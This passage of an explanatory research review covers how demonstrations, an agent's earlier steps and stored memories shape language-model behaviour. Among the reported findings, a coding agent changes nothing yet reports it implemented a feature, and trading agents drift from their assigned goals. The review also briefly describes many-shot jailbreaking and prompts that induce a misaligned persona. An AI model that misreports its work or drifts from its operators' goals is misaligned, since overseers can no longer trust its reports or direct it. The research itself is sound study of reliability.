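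| Five | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 43.3% |

Every model scored best with one example, though R1-7B did equally well with four. Adding more examples usually lowered the score, but never below the score with no examples. Each test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences mean little.

The scores without examples probably explain the disagreement. The model that Ge and colleagues call R1-7B scored 6.7% in their test and 42.0% in *From Harm to Help*. The competitions were from different years, but a gap this large suggests that something in Ge and colleagues' set-up was holding the model back. They used a bare "Question" and "Answer" template and always took the most probable token, which can make a model repeat itself endlessly. Without examples, R1-32B produced second-guessing phrases such as "wait" an average of 414 times per question. With five examples,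 the average fell to 2.6 and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The examples seem to have made up for the poor set-up, mainly by showing the models a short, orderly form of answer.

One of their own results supports this explanation. R1-8B, the only DeepSeek model in the study to score well on AIME 2024 without examples, fell from 36.7% to 23.3% when given five. The two studies also used different examples. Those of Ge and colleagues were a paragraph long, so they offered a pattern to follow without thousands of tokens of someone else's reasoning.

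Later results fit the idea that examples help most when a model does badly without them. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of roughly 8 billion weights on the mathematics test MATH500, with and without three randomly chosen, correct worked solutions before each problem. The examples raised the score of Gemma 4, the weakest model without them, from 67.7% to 77.9%. They lowered Qwen3's score from 83.2% to 79.8%, and that of Ministral 3, the strongest, from 87.5% to 68.1%. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, examples lowered all three scores by about 2 to 5 points.

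The number of examples seems to matter less than whether there are any. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) examines models that read images as well as text. In three of them, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total loss in accuracy. Two SmolVLM models lost almost no accuracy at the first example, then declined gradually as more of their outputs came out malformed. Trimming a long list of examples would help models like these two but not models like the other three, which need either no examples or different ones.

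### Scripted replies that break an instruction

Demonstrations can also contradict an explicit instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how many contrary examples it takes before a model stops obeying. In each trial, a user told the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for instance with "USA". Between 1 and 50 scripted turns followed, in which the assistant answered factual questions with "EU" instead. The user then asked one more question, and the model wrote its own answer.

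The main experiment tested 13 models on 13 instructions, and a follow-up added three more instructions. Five of the original 13 required a fixed phrase. The other eight required a full response, such as translating the question into Russian when the scripted replies translated it into French, or writing code in JavaScript when the scripted replies used Python. Camassa and Shiller ran 35 sets of questions at each of twelve lengths. The table shows average compliance with the instruction across all lengths for 7 of the 13 models.

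| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

Models varied widely in how many scripted replies it took to reduce their compliance. With fixed phrases, GPT-5.2 fell to 50% compliance or below after one scripted reply, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after sixteen. Llama 3.3 still complied 95% of the time after fifty, and Camassa and Shiller could not identify why. General ability did not predict compliance on fixed phrases. On full responses, models that scored higher on IFBench tended to comply more, but with 13 models the correlation was just short of statistical significance.

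Training clearly has some influence on compliance. Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1, an open model. After the first stage, in which the model imitated good answers, it complied 4% of the time on both fixed phrases and full responses. After training on preferences between answers, it complied 11% of the time on fixed phrases and 22% on full responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised neither rate.

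### What the instruction asked for

Models resisted the scripted replies for longer when the instruction agreed with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time when the scripted replies said the opposite. When the instruction and the scripted replies were swapped, it followed the instruction 6% of the time.

This complicates the averages in the table. A model that declines to keep saying the earth is flat scores lower on compliance, though many users would prefer that behaviour. The published figures imply that Opus complied about 60% of the time on the neutral "USA" instruction, somewhat above its average of 49%. Most of the other models showed much smaller differences. Across all 13 models, compliance was 33% for the true statement about the earth and 23% for the false one.

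### Varied replies, reasoning and warnings

Full responses differ from fixed phrases in that they vary from turn to turn and require the model to engage with the question. To test these differences separately, Camassa and Shiller gave three models new instructions. One required the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which takes engagement but produces a single word. Two others required a few sentences about a fixed topic, geography or animals, whatever the question was. These replies varied but needed no engagement.

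GPT-5.2 complied 17% of the time when classifying, close to its 10% on the neutral phrase, but 79% and 94% of the time when writing about the fixed topics. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main protection, perhaps because copying heads match an identical repeated word most easily. However, Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, complying 93% of the time when classifying but only 51% and 73% when writing about the fixed topics, so only two of the three models support the conclusion.

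Turning on reasoning helped both models the researchers tried it with. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full responses. The 17% comes from a separate comparison in the paper, which elsewhere gives 10%. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full responses.

The reasoning did not always control the answer. In one trial, Hermes-4 reasoned that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and that it should say "USA" from then on, but it still answered "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, it concluded that the user must have meant French when asking for Russian. The first failure looks like pattern-following that the reasoning did not stop, while the second is a judgement about what the user wanted.

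Camassa and Shiller also tested a version in which the user told the model that the assistant's earlier replies were scripted, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to follow the instruction. They tested six models on the neutral phrase, with only 15 trials at each length. Compliance rose from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% in Gemma-3 27B. It rose less in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 37% to 46%, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 7% to 11%.

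Llama 3.3 instead fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise, but the drop is too large for that, even in a small sample. Perhaps the long explanation, which mentions both phrases, made it less clear which one to produce. Because of this drop, the average improvement across the six models was not statistically significant. The warning also repeated the instruction, so the other models' gains may not come entirely from being told about the script.

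### Predicting their own behaviour

In a further test with the fixed phrases, Camassa and Shiller asked each model, just before the final question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average. But the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials, so predicting "the pattern" every time would have been right 73.2% of the time.

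The models predicted compliance in 14.3% of trials, about half the true rate. Llama 3.3 was furthest off, predicting that it would comply 14% of the time and complying 93% of the time. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted correctly in practically every trial, but they rarely complied and rarely predicted that they would. An auditor who asked a model how it would behave in such a conversation would therefore learn least about the models that resist the pattern.

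Asking the models to predict their behaviour also changed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14% after it made a prediction, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. A model's prediction becomes part of the context, so a prediction that it will say "EU" may make the model even more likely to say it. For GPT-5.2, the question may have worked more as a reminder of the instruction.

### How much examples should count against an instruction

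A model should not simply disregard examples that contradict an instruction, because the instruction may be out of date or written for another task. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked out how a perfect Bayesian reasoner would weigh a written description of a task against examples of it.

They used a problem in which everything is measurable. The task is a hidden list of d numbers, each example gives a noisy clue about the list, and the description is a guess at the whole list. The guess has a precision c, which is higher the closer it is likely to be. Nguyen and colleagues then asked how many examples would reduce the reasoner's error as much as the description does. If the description certainly concerns the right task, and the reasoner otherwise knows very little, the answer is about:

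c + d + 1

With five hidden numbers and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it concerns the wrong task, its value drops to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. A precise guess at the wrong list is useless, and without examples the reasoner can't tell whether the list is wrong. After seeing 100 examples, the reasoner can check, and the same doubtful description is worth a further 83.5 examples.

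Nguyen and colleagues then gave language models the same kind of problem and stated the description's precision and reliability in the prompt. Without reasoning, every model made far too little use of a very precise description. Reasoning brought most of them close to the ideal. It also led the three models tested on this point to rely less on a description when the examples contradicted it, as they should. Reasoning had an effect in the same direction on GPT-5.2 and Hermes-4, which gave a written instruction too little weight until they could reason.

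The same reasoning applies to the scripted conversations, even though an order from a user differs from a guess about hidden numbers. An assistant's earlier replies are direct evidence of what it did but only indirect evidence of what the user wants. They are evidence of what the user wants because the user didn't object, and someone who asked for Russian and kept getting French would probably complain.

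Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the user meant the instruction, and each wrong reply that passes without complaint is 1.5 times as likely if the user is content with the pattern. If the replies were independent evidence, twelve would make it more likely than not that the user is content, because 1.5^12 is about 130, which exceeds the starting odds of 99 to 1. The real number should be higher, because the replies aren't fully independent: a user who isn't reading them won't object to any of them. Hermes-4's conclusion after 43 French replies is therefore at least arguable, but switching after one reply is not. Once the user has said that the replies were scripted, they shouldn't count as evidence, however many there are.

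### Numbers that change a guest list

Examples can also affect answers they have no logical connection to. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) gave three Claude models five examples of an assistant naming a number when asked to think of one. The prompt then asked for 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Some sets of numbers were neutral, such as 284 and 517. Others were associated with luck, science fiction, emergencies or crime, and one set contained extremist codes, including 14, 88 and 1488, which white supremacists use.

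Abram ran each set 100 times and counted the guests who were dark or authoritarian figures. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, gave much the same lists whatever the numbers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted towards darker guests, and after the extremist codes a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted the same way, but a quarter to half as much, and never produced a list made up only of Nazi leaders.

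The extremist codes may work by suggesting a persona. The prompt presents the numbers as the assistant's own choices, and an assistant that chooses 14, 88 and 1488 probably wouldn't invite Marie Curie. But associations can't explain the whole effect, because Sonnet's lists also became darker after lucky numbers. Abram's early hypothesis is that a mismatch between the style of the examples and the expected answer is enough to disrupt the model's output. The neutral numbers are therefore a better baseline for measuring the effect of the associations than a prompt with no examples.

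The same experiment showed clear format leakage. When the examples contained nonsense words such as "blarn" and "trivok" instead of numbers, Sonnet replied with more nonsense about 40% of the time and named no guests.

This was a small study by one researcher, with one task and models from one company. Abram argues that more capable models are more vulnerable because they have learned more about what the numbers stand for. Three models are too few to establish that, and the most capable one shifted less than the middle one. The models may also differ in their safety training.

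Examples closer to real misconduct can have broader effects. Camassa and Shiller cite a 2026 paper by Afonin and colleagues, which found that a few narrow examples in a prompt can lead a model to adopt a broadly misaligned persona. They also cite many-shot jailbreaking, an attack described in 2024 that fills the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The chance that the model complies with the next request rises predictably with the number of exchanges.

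## How an agent copies earlier steps in the same task

By the fiftieth step of a task, an agent's context contains 49 earlier situations, each followed by the action the agent took. A few-shot prompt has the same form, so the model can copy its earlier actions as it would copy demonstrations. Unlike demonstrations, which people usually choose and check, these steps become examples without anyone checking them.

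Suppose an agent has to enter 200 receipts into an expenses form that requires dates with the month first. It enters the early ones with the day first, and the form accepts them because a date like 4/7 is valid either way. By the thirtieth receipt, the context contains 29 examples of the wrong order and one instruction, much further up, to put the month first. Scripted assistant turns put similar pressure on models, but here the agent produced the examples itself.

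Copying earlier steps is often right. An agent that has worked out how to enter one receipt should enter the next one the same way, and an agent that ignored its record would repeat finished work. But an agent may copy a mistake as readily as a good step.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 40 and "river" is −15, and the user names them in that order, the correct totals are 40 and then 25.

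Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

Small mistakes add up on any long task. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of t flawless steps is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to half after about 69 steps and to about 37% after 100. Qwen3-32B's chance of a flawless run fell to half far sooner, because its accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on. If accuracy falls steadily from 99% to 95% over 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is about 5%.

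The context was getting longer and filling up with the model's own mistakes, and either could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each new total against the previous one, so correctly adding to a wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

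Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length does some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect **self-conditioning**, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

Self-conditioning lowers accuracy only after the first mistake, because until then the agent has no mistakes to copy. Suppose accuracy is 99% per step until the first mistake and 90% from then on. Compared with accuracy that stays at 99%, the chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37%, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3. Many real tasks tolerate one mistake that the agent later fixes, but several mistakes are harder to repair.

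Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but they were no less affected by earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes. Their accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a context, and a context full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake.

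Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks rather than continue text. Another is that their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

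A running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). Unlike the main experiment, this analysis had no controlled comparison.

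### Copying and distraction

A cluttered record can also cause mistakes by distracting the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated this effect from copying with a 400-step ledger task. At every step, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, had to report a simple sum and the number of records it had processed so far. It made no counting mistakes in 20 ordinary runs, a total of 8,000 steps.

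Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. The model miscounted in all 20 runs on each of two machines, although its sums stayed almost as accurate. The inserted text contained no false count to copy, so it caused the first mistake by distraction. In a separate test without the irrelevant text, Serval raised one earlier count in the history by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

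Distraction can produce a wrong count, which copying then preserves. But the task involved continuing from the previous count, so the model may have been applying an "add one" rule rather than blindly continuing a pattern. An agent that relies on its own notes of what it has done faces the same problem, because an error in the last entry carries into the next.

Serval also tried reminding the model of the true count. A reminder before every message corrected the planted error within two steps in all 20 runs. It also prevented every counting mistake in 200-step runs with irrelevant text, while 19 of 20 runs with neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder still had mistakes. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. In five of 15 runs the count never recovered, and in four others it stayed correct for a sustained period before going wrong again. Repeating the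 task's rules before every record made things worse, and the count went wrong in six of eight runs. The useful reminders gave the exact count, which an agent outside an experiment would need some reliable way to obtain.

In a more realistic setting, earlier failures also lower performance in two ways, through their content and through the text they add. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, paused ALFWorld runs partway through and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. The insertions didn't change the simulated house or the number of actions left. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 for a neutral turn. Three failed actions lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8 points and three neutral turns by 5.6 to 5.9, so about two-thirds of the harm from three failures came from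 the extra text alone.

Seeing a failed action in its record may make an agent more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), six small models with up to 1.7 billion weights chose between four possible tool calls, one of which would fail. After the record showed that this call had failed, the probability of choosing it rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the wording of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Frontier models may handle error messages much better, but the experiment shows why a clearer message can fail to stop a model from repeating a failed call.

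### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also copy the purpose behind its earlier steps. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its original instructions over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulation where models managed the share portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital.

In the harder tests, the agent's lasting goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to that end, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the lasting goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched back, even after 64 steps, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

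One explanation for the drift was that the original instruction was now far back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone was not the main cause. But repeated tokens may be easier to ignore than ordinary text, so this does not rule out distraction.

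Arike and colleagues tested for pattern-matching by keeping the user messages from the profit phase but replacing all the agent's replies and tool results with random text. An agent that copied these replies would write more nonsense and make no trades, which counts as drift. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and the models most affected tended to be those that drifted most in the original test. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. The test also shows that agents copy meaningless replies, which is not quite the same as adopting a goal from meaningful ones.

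Copying earlier steps can also keep an agent on its assigned goal. When the instructions forcefully stated a single goal, the agents stayed close to it despite messages urging them to change. Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent can stay on its goal by repeating its own early, correct trades. Switching goals is harder because the agent has to act differently from nearly every earlier step in its record.

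Models also continued records written by other models. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to the lasting goal when continuing a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude never bought the wrong kind of stock in 240 runs of its own, but it sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o mini's record. Most of the individual differences were not significant.

### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made such handovers their main test. They used a similar trading simulation and newer models, usually with profit as the assigned goal, and measured drift at each step with this formula:

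drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

Drift is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when all of it is in the wrong ones. A portfolio with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Because the formula measures current holdings, an agent can return to 0 by selling the wrong stocks.

Working alone for 30 steps, all the newer models drifted little or not at all from their goal, despite messages from stakeholders urging them to consider the environment. Menon and colleagues then gave them a 30-step record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to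 act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

The models had more trouble with a longer handover, in which GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary environmental goal and ten more after it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others applied the new goal only to their own purchases, putting new money into profitable stocks but keeping the environmental stocks they had inherited.

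GPT-5.1's consistency may come partly from how strictly it follows the system prompt. When a system message and a user message set opposite goals, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system message in every run. But this can't fully explain resistance to drift, because Qwen3-235B ranked next on that test and still drifted after handovers. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

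These results come from ten runs per condition, and the first handover test used a single record. The simulation also sent messages praising GPT-4o-mini once it had drifted. A successor therefore saw both the wrong trades and apparent approval of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the inherited drift came from copying.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues measured drift as the share of possible ordering mistakes that the queue contained. After a handover under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. The better recovery may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The models' values may also have affected the results, since an agent that moves a dying uninsured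 patient up the queue may be objecting to the goal rather than losing track of it.

### Does reasoning solve the problem?

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking fixed self-conditioning, but Menon and colleagues found that it only reduced inherited drift and did not help every model. In the 32-step handover, both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to return to the goal.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. In the running sum, the dictionary and the user's words remain in the context, so a model that reasons can work out its answer without relying on the pattern of its earlier replies, and it has nothing to undo. A trading agent has a portfolio from its earlier steps as well as a record of them. It has to notice that earlier purchases were wrong and then reverse them, which it can't do just by reasoning afresh about what to buy next.

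One of Menon and colleagues' own tests supports this reading, because reasoning did help a model break with its earlier behaviour. They let the model pursue profit for 15 steps and then changed the system prompt to the environmental goal without announcing the change. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version usually switched.

It helps less when the model has to find a flaw in work that looks finished. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent coding agents the same programming tasks twice, once from a clean start and once from files left by another agent. That agent had declared the work complete, but it failed hidden tests. The agents that took over ran with the highest reasoning effort available and saw only the original request and the files, not the record of how the other agent had worked.

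| Agent | Clean start | Inherited files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The table shows success on DeepSWE, the larger of two sets of tasks. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs that started from inherited files, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same agents passed most of those tests when given a clean start. Li and colleagues call this **acceptance bias**, because the agents judged what remained to be done by the inherited work rather than by the request. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the files, ran the existing tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature.

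Trusting the files was a fairly reasonable first guess, since the median set already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests and nothing indicated a problem. But the agents had the request throughout and could have checked the work against it point by point. GPT-6 Sol did this best. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, it had identified the defect and tried to repair it, so finding the problem was only part of the difficulty.

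### Trimming the record

The simplest way to stop an agent from copying a mistake is to remove the mistake from its context. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running sum, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. This works because each new total depends only on the previous one. But an agent that dropped the early turns of a software project might forget a requirement or repeat a test.

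In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, deleting the most recent failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, though on a different set of runs. But Gumaan found that in the small models, deleting a failed call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and left task success unchanged, because it restored the same context that had produced the failed call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the model's tendency to repeat the call and eliminated exact repeats.

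Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models and found another drawback of deleting failed steps. Some errors call for another attempt, while others, such as a refused permission, mean that the agent should stop and tell the user. When the researchers removed the failed call and its result, Llama models had severe trouble stopping. This did not happen when the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a user message with advice about the error. Software that added such messages raised success on one benchmark by 10.5 to 14.2 points but made no measurable difference on another.

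An agent's record of earlier errors can also show how it fixed them. *When to Intervene* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors after recovering from an earlier one, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. These rates may partly reflect that some agents are good at fixing certain errors. But if the earlier recovery itself helps, trimming it from the record would remove that help.

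### Correcting the record

Editing a mistake in an agent's record does not undo its effects in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), using agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers saved 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one with different versions of the record. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

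The score was 50% with the record unchanged. It rose to 66% when a note beside the mistake identified it and gave the correct value, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. When Pakhomov and colleagues instead rewrote the agent's action as if it had entered the correct value, while the grid still contained the wrong one, the score fell to 44%.

Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain most of the loss, which was on squares other than the one in question. The agent may have treated that square as finished, but this would account only for the loss there. The note also came in a user message, while the rewritten value appeared as the agent's own action, so models may simply give more weight to a user's correction.

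A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, also varied whether an agent's change to a database was actually made. In each case, the record reported either success or failure. When the change was absent, a false report of success cut task completion from 45% to 28%. When it was present, a true report of success raised completion from 38% to 49%. A false report of failure could also lead to duplicate work. When the change had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report, compared with 4% after a true one. A system that summarizes or repairs an agent's history therefore has to check the actual state of the task before it records a step as done.

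### Restarting

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues for clearing the context before each new attempt, which removes all the old mistakes at once. If attempts were independent, as is usually assumed, agents would solve 98.6% of tasks within three tries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but they solved 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and uses a model to estimate that they make each step 7.1 times as likely to fail. However, differences in task difficulty could produce the same gap, since an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

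In a small experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), however, giving agents a fresh context changed how they failed without raising their success rate. Restarting can't help much when the model lacks the ability or information to solve the task.

It also discards useful work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares four ways to pass an interrupted programming task to another agent: the files alone, a summary, structured notes or the full history. A successor given only the files has to repeat tests and work out again what its predecessor intended. Structured notes help most when the predecessor has already tested something, because the files don't show what failed or how the predecessor responded. But notes can omit crucial evidence, and a successor may trust its predecessor's interpretation too much.

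Clearing the context also leaves any changes to the files in place. The successors in Li and colleagues' experiment had no old record to copy. They could have discarded the inherited changes and started from the original code, but none did, so a true restart requires resetting the files as well as the conversation.

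## How an agent reuses stored runs and lessons from past tasks

Many agents keep records after a task ends so that they don't have to work out the same procedure again. A mistake in a stored record can affect hundreds of later tasks, while one that stays in a run's context can affect only the rest of that run. The mistake can also spread to new records, because the agent stores runs that the faulty record influenced.

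### The memory cycle

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, distinguish systems that store whole trajectories, systems that correct or comment on them, and systems that draw general rules from many of them. All three follow roughly the same cycle:

1. The agent finishes a task.
2. Software stores the trajectory, or a language model writes a lesson from it and the software stores that.
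3. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the records that look most similar and puts them in the context.
4. The agent does the new task with those records in view.
5. The software stores the new run or a lesson from it, and the cycle repeats.

An error can enter at several points. The agent may make a mistake during the task, the lesson may give the wrong reason for the run's success, or the search may return a record about a different kind of task. A record that was right when stored may also be wrong by the time the agent retrieves it. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails without an obvious sign and can still appear relevant in a search. If the agent copies a mistake from a record, step 5 adds a second copy of it to the store.

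### How closely agents follow a retrieved run

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records. It had 2,392 questions and retrieved four past runs for each.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 traffic situations and retrieved one past run for each.
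- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. It had 1,200 cases and retrieved three past runs for each.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much each new task resembled the retrieved one, and how much the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. For the medical agent, they converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, then used a plagiarism detector to compare the code. For the network agent, they compared the measured features of the traffic and the meaning of the answers. The outputs were more alike when the tasks were more alike, a pattern they call **experience-following**.

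The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. Similar questions usually have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. The researchers also plotted running averages, and two averages that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause. The paper's appendix describes the driving measure as a comparison between the planned path and the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

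A further test with the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved situations but replaced the agent's own past paths with correct ones. The agent did better from the start, so the content of the records clearly affected its plans. When the system had stored every run or filtered them only loosely, the gap between the two versions grew as the agent did more tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this **error propagation**, in which the agent copies errors from retrieved runs into new runs and can then copy them again from those.

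### Filtering what enters the store

The main experiment compared four policies for adding runs to the store, all starting with the same small store. The fixed policy never added any. The automatic filter relied on a language model's judgement, which for the medical agent was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict filter checked each result against the known answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

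| What the system added | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that passed the automatic filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed the strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run made the medical and driving agents perform worse than adding nothing. The automatic filter nearly doubled the medical agent's accuracy, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with a fixed store. The strict filter worked best throughout, but it relies on an answer key, which an agent in real use rarely has, so the filter's results show what a very good reviewer might achieve.

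A small calculation shows why even a leaky filter can help. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks after retrieving a correct run and on 30% after retrieving a faulty one. If s is the share of correct runs in the store, then:

success rate = 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s

If the system stores every run, s, the share of stored runs that succeeded, drifts towards the agent's success rate, and both settle at 60%. If a filter keeps every success and a fifth of the failures, s settles at about 94% and the success rate at about 77%, close to the 80% that a perfect filter would give. The calculation leaves out one benefit of a growing store: the agent can find closer matches to its current task.

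### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting stored records. The **periodic rule** deletes a record the agent has rarely or never retrieved lately. For the medical agent, that meant not once in the last 200 tasks. The **history rule** deletes a record the agent has retrieved several times if the tasks that used it went badly on average. A combined policy uses both rules.

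With the strict filter, the history rule raised the medical agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. The combined policy reached 42.9% and cut the store from 1,012 records to 248. The published formula for the combined policy deletes only records that fail both tests, which should leave more records than either rule alone. But 248 is fewer than either rule left on its own, so the policy used in the experiment seems to have deleted records that failed at least one test.

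With the automatic filter as the judge, the history rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge harms such a system by admitting bad runs and later deleting good ones.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the history rule's benefit to a second problem, **misaligned experience replay**, in which a record looks like the new task but gives the agent little usable guidance. The records the rule deleted had matched their tasks about as well as the others, but the agent's outputs resembled them much less. Such a record may be free of mistakes but answer a different question that sounds the same. However, the agent's outputs would also differ from a bad record if it had sensibly departed from it, so comparing outputs can't separate the two cases.

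### Lessons that return after deletion

A lesson is shorter than a run and easier to apply, but writing one requires judging why the run succeeded. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a wrong judgement could outlast the lesson that contains it.

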